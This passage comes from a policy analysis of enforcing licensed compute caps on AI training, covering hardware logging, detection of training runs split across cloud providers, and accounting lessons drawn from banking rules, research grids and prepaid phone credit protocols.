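Petrie and Aarne concede that attackers with specialised laboratories can probably defeat the best current enclosures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the approach could still work, because opening and editing thousands of chips one by one would be impractical even for a state. This argument works well for off-switches, where the attacker gains one chip at a time, but is much weaker for logs that travel with the data. Guarantee processors accept one another's logs as genuine, so someone who extracted the signing key from a single processor could pass an entire model through it and give the model a new, nearly empty log. An auditor might notice that the total was implausibly small for the model's size, but a careful forger would choose a believable number.

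Control of the firmware is just as important, since anyone who can change the firmware can change the count. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor accept an update only if a set number of approved parties have signed it. If the United States and China both had to sign, neither could loosen the rules alone, but either could delay an urgent security fix. To check for hidden weaknesses, the parties would publish the processor's design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips.

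States that import their chips may still object to hardware that foreign governments can switch off. Petrie and colleagues therefore offer a version that only issues signed statements and cannot stop the chip. A domestic licensing scheme would face fewer objections, because the government that issued the licence could also approve the firmware.

### How soon it could exist

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated both on-chip metering and FlexHEG's signed claims as "requires R&D", the third of its four levels. The rating means a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing FlexHEG prototype, but it measures power and does not pass counts between chips.

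The published estimates of how long the work would take vary with the type of hardware.

| Approach | Time to develop | Time for older chips to fall out of use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing in firmware (Petrie, 2024) | Up to 1 year | Not needed for chips that accept the update | Up to 1 year |
| FlexHEG by firmware or added parts (Petrie and Aarne) | 2–4 years, if integration is easy | Not needed for chips that can be adapted | 2–4 years |
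| FlexHEG built into new chips (Petrie and Aarne) | 1–4 years | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years |
| On-chip metering (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*) | 1.5–4 years | 4 years | 5.5–8 years |

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for the rest of the decade. They estimated that this was possible only if everything went well and work began at once. If a chip manufacturer started at the end of 2026, built-in hardware would displace older chips in frontier training between 2030 and 2034.

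The quickest route to a full FlexHEG may be to replace the network card that connects each server to the rest of the data centre. Another company could make the replacement, and operators could fit it to existing servers. But in a rack such as Nvidia's NVL72, 72 chips exchange data over their own links, so the card would miss that traffic. A rack could count as a single source if something inside it recorded the work of all 72 chips. The guarantee processor would also have to cover the separate network that carries internet traffic and saved copies of the model, since a developer could use that network to move a model between providers.

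*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the effect on performance an open question. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encryption, which protects the logs in transit, would take about 0.5 percent of an H100's computing power for traffic to the wider network and 3 percent for the faster links between neighbouring chips. That overhead seems tolerable, but it excludes the work of reading and merging the logs.

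## One run divided among several providers

Chips that pass their compute counts along with the data would automatically total the compute used in a divided run, but they are years away. Until then, a regulator would have to combine the providers' own records, which list customers and hours but not models.

Developers have ordinary reasons to use several providers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some of the largest AI developers mainly use rented capacity, and Copenhagen Economics' *Study on compute for GenAI* (2025) found that buyers often combine several clouds, or rented chips with their own. Another reason is that it is hard to get enough power for the largest clusters at one site, as Kryś, Sharma and Egan explain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). They give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples of models trained in several data centres. If the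 developer gives every provider the same licence number, the registry only has to add up the providers' reports.

Compute structuring is meant to prevent that sum. The name comes from banking, where structuring means breaking up a large transaction so that no part triggers a report.

### What each provider can see

Suppose two developers each hold a licence for 10^26 FLOP and train for 100 days on H100s at four providers, averaging 40 percent of the chips' peak 16-bit throughput. Developer A gives its licence number to all four providers, while Developer B rents under four different company names.

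| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| H100s at each provider | 7,000 | 8,800 |
| FLOP at each provider | 2.4 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Total | 9.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Share of the cap | 96% | 120% |

Developer B passes its cap on the 84th day, when each provider has supplied 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Even at the end of the run, no provider has supplied more than 30 percent of the cap. The size of the jobs doesn't reveal B's overrun either, because if A let its run continue for another 25 days, each provider would have supplied A with 3 × 10^25 FLOP as well. The registry would notice A's overrun as soon as it added up four reports, but it could notice B's only after someone discovered that the four customers were the same developer.

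Heim and colleagues think a provider can fairly easily detect a run spread over its own data centres, but that it is much harder for anyone to detect one spread over several companies. They were somewhat reassured by the number of providers a developer might need to avoid a threshold. If the threshold sits just above the largest existing models, and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. That argument works for a threshold, but a developer that wants to exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP by 20 percent needs only two providers, each supplying 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

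### Finding a divided run

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a method for finding such runs from providers' records. It rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and similar measurements without reading the customer's code or data.
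3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers report large jobs and their owners to each other or to a central regulator, perhaps with identifiers in place of names.
5. Developers want to finish training a frontier model within about 18 months.

In their fifth assumption, Seferis and Fist count the method as effective if avoiding detection makes the run take three years or more, because the rest of the field will have moved on by then. They don't expect to stop a determined developer altogether.

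They consider three kinds of structuring. A developer may run the parts one after another, with each job continuing from the model the last one produced. It may run them at the same time, with the jobs exchanging updates. Or it may disguise training as something else, such as inference or a weather simulation.

The method first sorts each job into one of three classes by checking its total FLOP, its speed in FLOP/s and the speed of the links between its servers against separate thresholds.

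| Class | Condition |
|---|---|
| Training | The customer declares it as training, or the job reaches all three thresholds |
| Potentially training | The job reaches one or two of the thresholds |
| Non-training | The job reaches none of them |

For a legal limit of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a total-FLOP threshold of 10^24. The threshold must be low because this step only selects the jobs that the method later adds together. If it were 10^26, none of Developer B's four jobs would qualify on size. At 10^24, a developer would need more than a hundred jobs to reach the limit without any of them qualifying.

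A job of 10^24 FLOP takes about 290 H100s for 100 days, so the threshold covers many customers far from the frontier. It still leaves out a lot of smaller work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a RAND model in which a developer hides the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 separate jobs. Even as a single job, BLOOM would fall below the 10^24 threshold, which seems reasonable when the licensed cap is more than a hundred times larger.

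The second step is a sum for each customer. Over every possible time interval, the method collects the jobs that could be training and adds up those that follow one another. It also adds up jobs that run at the same time, provided that they exchange more than a set amount of data, and finally combines the two groups. It marks the customer for inspection if either of these holds:

total FLOP ≥ legal limit

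total FLOP ÷ duration ≥ speed threshold

The speed check develops a suggestion by Heim and colleagues, who wanted providers to record how fast a customer was using compute as well as how much it had used. Otherwise, a provider might see only a short segment of a long run and judge it harmless. Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold low enough that training a frontier model without reaching it would take three or four years. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, the threshold would be about 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or roughly 2,700 H100s at 40 percent of peak.

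If Developer B had used one name, the method would have added its four jobs together, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Because it used four names, the method counts each job separately, but each runs at about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than three times the speed threshold. All four customers would therefore be due for inspection, and the inspectors might discover the connection between them.

The speed check is therefore useful against customers without a licence. It is of little use for checking a licensed developer, who has permission to train at that speed. The cap limits total compute, so a slow run can exceed it too.

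### How well the method holds up

Seferis and Fist present an argument with algorithms but did not run the method on any provider's records, so nobody knows how many divided runs it would miss or how many innocent customers it would mark for inspection. Providers could find out by planting artificial divided runs in old job records and having someone else apply the method.

The algorithm's greatest weakness is that it starts from a single customer's identifier. The third assumption is that each provider has verified the customer, but the sum works only if all the providers use the same identifier for that customer. If each provider uses its own code to protect privacy, the regulator can't match the codes. A common licence number would solve this for developers who cooperate.

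For the others, providers would have to find out who owns each customer. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip exporters, in high-risk cases, collect the names of parent companies, beneficial owners and major shareholders and check them using commercial screening services. They warn that these services may miss a sophisticated buyer with a complicated corporate structure if their data is out of date. Cloud providers could apply the same checks, with the same weakness. Heim and colleagues are more optimistic because very few customers can afford frontier training, so a provider can examine each one thoroughly.

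A regulator could also require every job above 10^24 FLOP to carry a licence number or an approved exemption. Developer B would then need more than twenty unlicensed jobs, each below that threshold, to hide the 2 × 10^25 FLOP by which it exceeded its cap. That is possible, but it would involve many more contracts and people than renting from four companies.

The assumption of fewer than ten providers is doubtful for a similar reason. Copenhagen Economics counted more than 100 providers of compute for generative AI. Most probably couldn't host an entire frontier run, but a provider needs far fewer chips to host a small part of one. Seferis and Fist say the exact number isn't important, but it does affect how providers should share information, since ten providers form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Heim and colleagues point out that companies sharing details of their customers' work could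 raise competition-law problems. A central registry would need only one connection to each provider, and rivals would not have to see each other's figures.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that this defence against structuring fails if customers can disguise training from the provider, because it depends on each provider classifying its own jobs correctly. This seems too strong, because the method classifies jobs by size and speed, and as Seferis and Fist observe, adding fake activity to a job can't reduce the compute it needs. A disguised job that reaches any one of the thresholds would still count as potentially training.

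This caution makes the middle class very broad. Seferis and Fist would set the link-speed threshold at roughly the speed of the best connections between chips, and a job has to meet only one threshold to qualify, so even a short job on well-connected servers could qualify. Large inference services would too. Seferis and Fist think false alarms would be a minor problem because only a few companies can pay for frontier training, but many more can rent a few fast servers. A classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's might be more useful for removing jobs from this class than for deciding which ones enter it.

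Some details of the algorithm would need fixing before use. Seferis and Fist apply the same speed threshold to combined jobs as to single ones, arguing that speed, unlike total compute, doesn't add up. The speeds of simultaneous jobs do add up, though those of consecutive jobs don't. The low threshold for total FLOP would catch most of the simultaneous jobs anyway.

Omitting finished jobs is more serious. The pseudocode takes only running or waiting jobs as input, although the accompanying text refers to all of a customer's jobs. Read literally, it would miss a run whose parts the developer submitted one at a time, each after the previous one had ended. A registry for a cap has to keep records of finished jobs because they have already used up part of the balance. It could also add up all the jobs under the licence instead of checking subsets, since adding a job never lowers the total and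 thirty jobs have more than a billion possible subsets.

For the same reason, a registry doesn't need to check whether a licensed developer's jobs exchange data. Seferis and Fist treat outside traffic as a warning sign because they think a training run normally has no reason to communicate with the outside world. That assumption is weaker now that developers train across several sites, and a lawful run at four providers has to exchange data between them. Outside traffic is still a useful warning sign when customers claim to be unrelated. Kryś and colleagues think providers could detect parts of a run that operate at the same time by looking at how much data the parts send and to which addresses, but that this would be difficult unless the providers shared information. They also judged in 2025 that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly.

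Seferis and Fist note that their method fails if the parts of a run can train almost independently and exchange very little data. The problem would be worse if the parts could also be small, because a hundred small jobs are harder to find than ten large ones. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections by March 2026. However, Epoch AI estimated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that the largest earlier runs of this kind used about a thousandth of frontier compute, and that such runs were unlikely to catch up this decade.

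If such training did reach the frontier, a shared identity would be the main link left between the parts of a run. In the most decentralised projects that Kryś and colleagues describe, volunteers contribute chips and no central organisation coordinates the work, so there might be no single customer to license.

### What banks add together

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (the eCFR), requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that either the cash paid in or the cash paid out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution.

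*Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation*, a ruling from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), applies the rule to a customer who gives cash to two agents of the same licensed company on one day. Neither agent knows about the other payment, but the company knows about both, and FinCEN restates that the test depends on what the institution knows. A cloud provider with several data centres is in a position similar to the company's and could add up its own records in the same way.

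The rule doesn't add up transactions at unrelated banks. A customer who deposits $3,000 in cash at each of four banks has deposited $12,000, 20 percent over the threshold, but no bank has to file a report under this rule. Developer B also exceeded its cap by 20 percent, using four cloud providers.

Avellar and Grunewald's model for cloud providers is section 314(b), a US arrangement under which financial institutions exchange indicators of suspicious activity. They think their proposed customer reports would probably need something similar, because a customer could spread its work over several clouds. Such exchanges help institutions recognise suspicious patterns, but they don't give anyone the running total for every customer that a cap requires.

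A cap also covers a longer period than the cash rule. The bank's total restarts each business day, so a customer could deposit $3,000 a day for four days at the same bank without reaching the threshold. The registry has to count a licensed run's compute from its first hour to its last. Keeping a total for that long would be a heavy burden for banks with millions of customers, but much more manageable for a registry with a few dozen licences.

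The cash threshold also shows how pressure can build over time to change a fixed number. It dates from 1970, and MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that lawmakers from both parties have urged FinCEN to raise it to reduce the burden on banks. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported in September that the Treasury was considering higher thresholds and might also take into account how long a bank had known its customer.

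A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would become outdated much sooner. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year, so they want experts to revise the thresholds regularly. Treating long-standing customers more leniently would be risky under a cap, because the developers most able to exceed it are likely to be their providers' oldest and largest customers.

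### Providers and states outside the scheme

Even if the registry matches customers perfectly, it will undercount a developer's compute when one provider doesn't report. If Developer A uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP at each of its four providers, and the fourth is in a country without a licensing scheme, the registry receives three reports totalling 9 × 10^25 FLOP. It shows a tenth of the cap still available, although the developer has used 120 percent of the cap.

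The other three providers might notice that part of the run is missing. Heim and colleagues explain that clouds measure the data entering and leaving a cluster, sometimes for billing, and that these records can indicate whether machines elsewhere took part in a run. But the amount of data is a poor measure of how much computing those machines did. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1.3 terabytes in 16-bit numbers, whether it has trained for a day or three months. A licence could therefore forbid the developer from bringing in a partly trained model from an unregistered provider, or the registry could deduct from the developer's cap the most compute that provider's chips could have supplied.

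Strict rules in one country may also push customers towards providers in another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives its highest feasibility rating to providers' power to cut off customers, but notes that customers can move to a less regulated country or use their own chips. Heim and colleagues warn that some governments may offer looser rules to attract investment, as Ireland did with low corporate taxes.

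Heim and colleagues suggest an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates national rules against money laundering. Most governments want to stop organised crime, but they agree much less about the risks of AI. To give states a reason to join, the United States and its allies could refuse to export advanced chips to countries without adequate oversight. Similarly, access to the US banking system already depends on meeting the Task Force's standards. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that restricting exports could damage the US chip industry and would work only while the United States and its partners led in chip technology.

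Secrecy law can prevent a willing provider from reporting. A company with data centres in several countries may have to disclose records under the law of its home country and keep them confidential under the law of the country where the chips are. The United States passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after it had trouble obtaining data that US companies held abroad. Customers also have reason to worry that governments might get their information. Heim and colleagues point to China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges Chinese citizens and companies to help with intelligence work, and to US orders in 2022 that gave the government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

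A licence could reduce the conflict by requiring the developer to consent to the disclosure of only its chip-hours to the registry. Consent would probably satisfy many confidentiality rules, but a company that conceals its connection to the licence would not give it.

The earlier suggestion that providers report to the government of the customer's own country may also fail to catch a divided run. If a developer rents through subsidiaries in four countries, each government might receive a report of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and see nothing wrong. Like the four providers, each government would know about only its part of the run, and they would have to combine their records to find the total.

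Two countries that share their totals can still get a meaningless sum if they count compute differently. Suppose a developer uses 20 million H100-hours in each country under a shared cap of 10^26 FLOP. Country X counts the hours at 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, and country Y counts them at the full peak.

| Method | State X | State Y | Total | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both count at 40% of peak | 2.8 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 57% |
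| Both count at full peak | 7.1 × 10^25 | 7.1 × 10^25 | 1.42 × 10^26 | 142% |
| Each uses its own method | 2.8 × 10^25 | 7.1 × 10^25 | 9.97 × 10^25 | 99.7% |

By X's method the developer has used little more than half its cap, and by Y's it exceeded the cap long ago, although the last row makes it look as if it stopped just short. The 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Y deducted for 20 million hours would have covered 50 million hours at X, so the developer would have a strong reason to move its work to X. If the providers exchanged raw chip-hours and converted them by one rule, they would remove this incentive.

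The states would also have to agree on which work counts. If Y counted synthetic data generation but X didn't, the developer could generate the data in X and train on it in Y. And if each state issued its own licence for 10^26 FLOP, the developer could use both to train one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP without breaking either. A shared cap therefore needs a rule that each run has one licence and one balance, whichever countries the chips are in.

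## Shared balances in research computing and prepaid phone networks

Even if every job carries the right licence number, two providers can spend the same part of a balance. Research computing centres and phone companies have dealt with this problem for about twenty years, because their customers draw on one account in many places and the account has to stay roughly correct during use.

### SweGrid's common bank

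SweGrid was a network of computing clusters at six Swedish research centres. The Swedish National Allocations Committee gave each project a monthly number of node-hours (a node is one machine in a cluster), which the project could use at one centre or several. *A Coordinated Accounting Solution for SweGrid* (Elmroth, Gardfjäll and colleagues, 2003) proposed a common bank to keep the accounts.

Elmroth and colleagues first asked the computing centres how they measured usage. Linköping used processor time on one machine and elapsed time on its clusters. Lund set quotas in processor time but reported elapsed time. This mismatch caused no trouble because nobody checked the quotas. Stockholm emailed projects that strayed far from their allocation but didn't stop them. Elmroth and colleagues chose elapsed time for the shared accounts and expected to value every cluster equally at first.

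The bank also had to prevent double spending. Suppose a project with 1,000 node-hours left submits six 1,000-hour jobs to different clusters at once. If each cluster only looks at the balance, all six jobs start. Elmroth and colleagues wanted the clusters to place a hold on the hours first:

1. The user sends a job to a cluster, naming the project and estimating how long the job will take.
2. The cluster asks the bank to hold enough node-hours to cover the estimate. The bank agrees only if it recognises the user and the balance is large enough.
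3. The cluster runs the job, extending the hold if the job has to wait in a long queue.
4. When the job ends, the cluster reports the time it took. The bank charges the project for that time and returns the rest of the hold.

The University of Bergen's *Activated “Gold” accounting system on hexagon* describes reservation and settlement on a single supercomputer, where each hour on a node counts as four processor-hours. When a user requests 10 nodes for 24 hours, the system reserves 960 processor-hours. If the job finishes after 15 hours, the system charges 600 and releases the other 360.

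Elmroth and colleagues rejected charging the full price in advance, because nobody knows exactly how long a job will run. They also rejected charging continuously, which they thought would overload the bank. Gardfjäll, Elmroth and colleagues tested the finished system in *Scalable Grid‐wide capacity allocation with the SweGrid Accounting System (SGAS)* (2008) and found that its checks did not limit how many jobs the clusters could accept.

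SweGrid's designers put the researchers' work ahead of a strict limit. If a cluster couldn't reach the bank, it was to run the job anyway, store the record and settle the account later. They also expected to let projects exceed their allocations slightly for a while. Sandholm, Gardfjäll and colleagues call this "soft" enforcement in *An OGSA-Based Accounting System for Allocation Enforcement across HPC Centers*. *Managing Service Levels in Grid Computing Systems*, a thesis on the system, adds that the clusters could run jobs at high or low priority. Linköping was already giving lower priority to projects that had used up their allocation. The National Supercomputer Centre (NSC) there still lets projects exceed their allocation, and stops them from starting new jobs only once they have recently run more than 1.5 times their allocated time. With the same tolerance, the holder of a licence for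 10^26 FLOP could use another 5 × 10^25 before anyone refused it a job.

One difficulty in the 2003 proposal also applies to training runs split across providers. A user might submit ten jobs that must run together and exchange data. If nine start but the account has too little left for the tenth, the nine occupy their clusters without doing useful work. Elmroth and colleagues suggested obtaining all ten holds before starting any job. A developer splitting a training run would need the same guarantee, especially if the registry counted idle chips.

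SGAS later spread beyond Sweden, mainly as a way to record use. *A Nordic accounting system for Grid & HPC systems* (2016), from the Nordic e-Infrastructure Collaboration (NeIC), reports that users in Sweden, Norway and Finland all depended on it to report processor and storage use. NeIC also supported a newer system, Puhuri. *Federated Resource Allocation for HPC Services* (Livenson, Saar and colleagues, 2025) describes Puhuri as covering the whole process, from applying for computer time to reporting its use.

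### ACCESS credits

ACCESS, the US programme that replaced XSEDE, gives researchers time on many publicly funded machines. It avoids most double spending by dividing the balance before any work begins. Researchers receive credits and exchange them for an allowance on a particular machine. Once they have exchanged a credit, they can't spend it on another machine, so the machines don't need to check a shared account before each job.

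A credit is worth about one core-hour (one processor core for one hour) or one gigabyte of storage, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. Each machine's operator sets a fixed exchange rate for it. On Jetstream2, a research cloud, one credit covers an hour on one virtual core of an ordinary processor. On a machine with a GPU or a large memory, each virtual core uses two credits an hour. A GPU machine with 32 virtual cores therefore uses 64 credits an hour, regardless of how heavily the GPU is used.

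Jetstream2 also charges for machines that users aren't running, at 75 percent of the normal rate for a suspended machine and 50 percent for a stopped one. A compute registry could treat reserved but idle chips the same way. If a developer left 10,000 H100s stopped for a day, the registry would deduct 120,000 chip-hours, or 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 percent of peak.

According to ACCESS's *Use credits*, the three smaller types of project can have up to 400,000, 1.5 million and 3 million credits. Researchers get half at the start and the other half after submitting a progress report. A 400,000-credit project therefore starts with enough for 200,000 ordinary core-hours on Jetstream2, or 100,000 on its GPU machines. The largest projects apply for hours on named machines instead of credits, so the users who would be most affected by an error in the exchange rate don't depend on it.

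A regulator could divide a licence similarly, allowing 4 × 10^25 FLOP at provider A and 3 × 10^25 each at B and C. The developer couldn't exceed 10^26 in total as long as each provider enforced its own share. But if the developer used up its share at A while B's chips were broken, it would have to move some of B's share to A before continuing there. The Zwicky Transient Facility's *ACCESS allocation management*, a guide for one astronomy project, explains that ACCESS users can make such changes by turning unused hours back into credits. The new machine's operator may refuse the exchange if the machine is too busy, and according to Jetstream2, a new allocation can take up to four hours to become active. In that time, 20,000 waiting H100s could have performed 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

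That four-hour delay affects when work can start, not when use is reported. The credit guide sets no common deadline for usage reports and no common penalty for overspending. Splitting the balance makes these rules less urgent, because a late report from one machine doesn't affect what a researcher can spend on another.

### One award on four commercial clouds

CloudBank is closer to an AI developer's situation. Researchers receive an award in dollars and can spend it on Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud and Microsoft Azure. CloudBank has been in production as an ACCESS resource since 5 December 2025.

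CloudBank creates the researcher's account on each cloud, so it has a record from the start of which accounts share the award. A regulator could similarly require developers to open their training accounts through the registry. According to ACCESS's *CloudBank*, the service monitors use continuously, charges it to the award and sends automatic alerts about spending. The clouds bill monthly, and CloudBank pays the bills for the researchers (San Diego Supercomputer Center [SDSC], 2025). In the earlier example of 40,000 H100s, a month's work uses 41 percent of a 10^26 FLOP cap, so monthly bills would be too slow for metering this use.

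Continuous monitoring is much better, but its value for a cap depends on how quickly each cloud updates its usage figures, and CloudBank's description doesn't include the length of the delay. AWS describes CloudBank's protection against overspending as planning and active monitoring, so the service seems to rely on people responding to alerts, with no automatic cut-off across all four clouds. This is reasonable for research, where deleting or halting someone's work could do more harm than a small overrun.

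Dollars are a poor unit for a compute cap, although they make it easy to add up use across clouds. At 40 percent of peak, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour. A developer that negotiated a price of $1 an hour could do twice as much training for the same money.

### How prepaid phones reserve credit

A prepaid phone company has to stop customers from spending more than they have paid, even when they make a call and use data at the same time. Bertz, Dolson and Lifshitz (2019) set out the standard protocol for this in *Diameter Credit-Control Application*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 8506. They explain that ordinary accounting isn't enough because it collects usage data only after the service has started. Checking the balance first isn't enough either, because the credit may be gone by the time the network charges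 for the call.

The protocol connects a gateway, the network equipment that provides the service, to a server that keeps the balance:

1. When a customer starts a session, the gateway asks the server for units, such as minutes or megabytes.
2. The server reserves part of the balance and grants the gateway a matching number of units.
3. The gateway counts the customer's use. When the units run out or their time limit expires, it reports the amount used and asks for more.
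4. The server deducts that amount and, if enough credit remains, makes another reservation.
5. At the end of the session, the gateway reports the final use and the server returns whatever is left of the reservation.

SweGrid reserved enough for a whole job, which suits jobs that take a few hours. A training run may last months, so reserving its full estimate at every provider would tie up much of the cap. The phone protocol reserves only enough for the next stretch of work and updates the balance as the session continues.

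The time limit is also useful for a registry, because a provider whose reservation expires every day has to report daily even when a job is running slowly. Bertz and colleagues advise gateways to ask for more units well before the old ones run out, so that the customer notices no interruption.

When the balance is nearly empty, the server can mark a grant as the last one. Once that grant is used up, the gateway may end the session, send the customer to a top-up page, or allow only certain services. A compute provider could likewise save the model and stop the job while the developer applied for a larger allowance. It could also let the developer use the chips to serve customers if the cap didn't apply to inference.

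Phone networks charge different prices for different services, and Bertz and colleagues let these share one reservation by giving each service a multiplier. A provider with H100s and a newer chip that has 2.5 times the peak rate could use multipliers of 1 and 2.5. It would ask for more compute when:

H100-hours × 1 + new-chip hours × 2.5 ≥ reserved H100-hours

This avoids what Bertz and colleagues call credit fragmentation, in which many small reservations tie up one account. It also lets the developer move work between the two chip types without asking the registry each time.

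Failures are harder to handle. If the gateway sends a request and gets no reply within the timeout, for which the recommended value is 10 seconds, it ends the session by default. The phone company can instead configure gateways to try another server or to continue without credit control. The server also runs a timer for each session, which may be set to twice the grant's time limit. If the server determines that the session has failed, it returns the reserved units to the customer's account. This rule is risky for a compute cap because the customer may already have used some of those units.

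### A licence shared by three providers

Suppose a developer has a licence for 10^26 FLOP and trains a model on 20,000 H100s at each of three providers, A, B and C. The registry deducts a fixed 40 percent of the 16-bit peak for every hour a job runs. One unit here is 10^24 FLOP, so the licence allows 100 units. Each provider reserves one unit at a time, which lasts about 35 hours.

Near the end of the run, the registry has recorded 95 units as used. Each provider has one unit reserved, and two units are free. The training method lets one provider continue for a few days when another stops.

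| Hour | What happens | Used | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A reports one unit used and reserves another | 96 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | B loses its connection and stops, having used 0.6 of its unit | 96 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | C finishes its unit and stops, but its report is delayed | 96 | 3 | 1 |
| 35 | A reports one unit used and reserves the last free unit | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| 40 | C's report arrives, but there is nothing left to reserve | 98 | 2 | 0 |
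| 70 | A reports its last unit used and stops | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| 80 | B reconnects, reports 0.6 used and returns 0.4 | 99.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The developer has used 99.6 units and can still use the remaining 0.4 at any of the three providers. C's late report didn't affect the total, because the registry had already set that unit aside, but it did affect which provider got the last unit. If the report had arrived on time, C would have taken the free unit at hour 20, and A would have had to stop at hour 35.

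The registry also kept B's unit reserved while B was disconnected. If it had followed the phone rule and returned the whole unit, A or C could have used it, bringing the recorded total to 100. When B reconnected and reported another 0.6, the developer would have been over the cap. A compute registry should therefore keep a reservation until it receives a usage report, or count the whole amount as used if no report ever comes. SweGrid's holds expired so that a crashed cluster couldn't lock up a project's hours for good. Under a cap, an auditor could instead release those hours after checking the provider's records.

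B may need to send its report several times before the registry confirms it. Bertz and colleagues give each session an identifier and number its requests, so the server can recognise a duplicate and deduct the use only once. They also advise making one part of the system responsible for detecting duplicates. If the registry had a backup server, both machines would need to share one list of reports.

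### The largest possible overshoot

Without reservations, the overshoot depends on when the providers check the balance. If they check only before a job starts, each of them can see the full cap and begin a job that uses all of it. For *n* providers, the worst case is:

overshoot = (*n* − 1) × cap

With three providers, the developer could use 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times its licensed cap. SweGrid's holds were meant to prevent this mistake.

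If the registry can stop running jobs when the reported total reaches the cap, the overshoot is limited to the work it hasn't yet heard about:

overshoot = combined speed × reporting delay

The three providers together perform 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP an hour, or 2.1 × 10^24 a day. With daily reports, the developer could exceed the cap by about 2.1 percent. If one provider's report were another two days late, its 20,000 chips could add 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, bringing the total overrun to 3.4 percent.

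Reservations change the calculation because the registry grants new units only from the free part of the balance. When it makes a grant, the used and reserved amounts together can't exceed the cap. A provider can break the cap only by continuing after its own reservation runs out, which Bertz and colleagues allow for when they note that reported use may be higher than the grant. The registry deducts any earlier excess before granting more, so only each provider's last reservation matters:

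overshoot = combined speed × time needed to stop

If every provider stops within a minute, the three could exceed the cap by at most 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.0014 percent. Releasing reservations when a connection fails can increase that overrun by as much as one full reservation per failure.

| Arrangement | Largest overshoot | Share of cap |
|---|---|---|
| Balance checked only before each job | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 200% |
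| Weekly reports, no reservations | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 14% |
| Daily reports, no reservations | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1% |
| Reservations, one released after a lost connection | 10^24 FLOP | 1% |
| Reservations held until the provider reports | 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.0014% |

These limits depend on the providers following the rules and metering accurately. If the providers kept running whenever the registry was unreachable, as SweGrid's clusters were supposed to, a week-long failure could again produce an overshoot of 14 percent. If their meters read 5 percent low, the developer could use 5.3 percent more than the cap even though every reservation balanced.

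### Choosing the size of a reservation

If the registry holds each reservation until it is settled, a larger reservation doesn't increase the largest overshoot. The regulator can therefore choose the size mainly to avoid interrupting training. In the example with 20,000 H100s at each provider, the options look like this:

| Reservation | Time it lasts | Share of cap that three providers hold |
|---|---|---|
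| 10^22 FLOP | 21 minutes | 0.03% |
| 10^23 FLOP | 3.5 hours | 0.3% |
| 10^24 FLOP | 35 hours | 3% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 15 days | 30% |

With the smallest reservations, the providers would make about 10,000 requests over the 49-day run, one every seven minutes. A server could easily handle that, but any failure lasting more than 21 minutes would stop a provider's chips.

With reservations of 10^23 FLOP, a six-hour failure would stop the provider for at least two and a half hours, even if it had just received a new grant. If the three providers trained in lockstep, the other two would have to wait as well. The developer would lose 150,000 chip-hours, worth $300,000 at $2 an hour. A registry that counted allocated hours would also deduct 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP for the idle chips.

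Reservations of 10^24 FLOP would comfortably cover the same failure if providers requested more when half remained. Providers would then have about 17 hours to restore the connection, if they could keep using the old reservation until the new one arrived. This would require a small change to Bertz and colleagues' protocol, in which a gateway that reports its use has no units left until the server replies.

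Very large reservations cause trouble near the end of the run. With 10^25 FLOP each, two providers might hold almost a fifth of the cap between them while the third had to stop. The registry could ask them to return what they didn't need, since the phone protocol lets the server request an early report, but a disconnected provider couldn't answer. It would be better to start with reservations of 10^24 FLOP and reduce them to 10^23 when, for example, 5 percent of the cap remained. The developer could also save its model more often from that point, so that it would have less work to repeat after an interruption.

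### Who benefits from an accurate count

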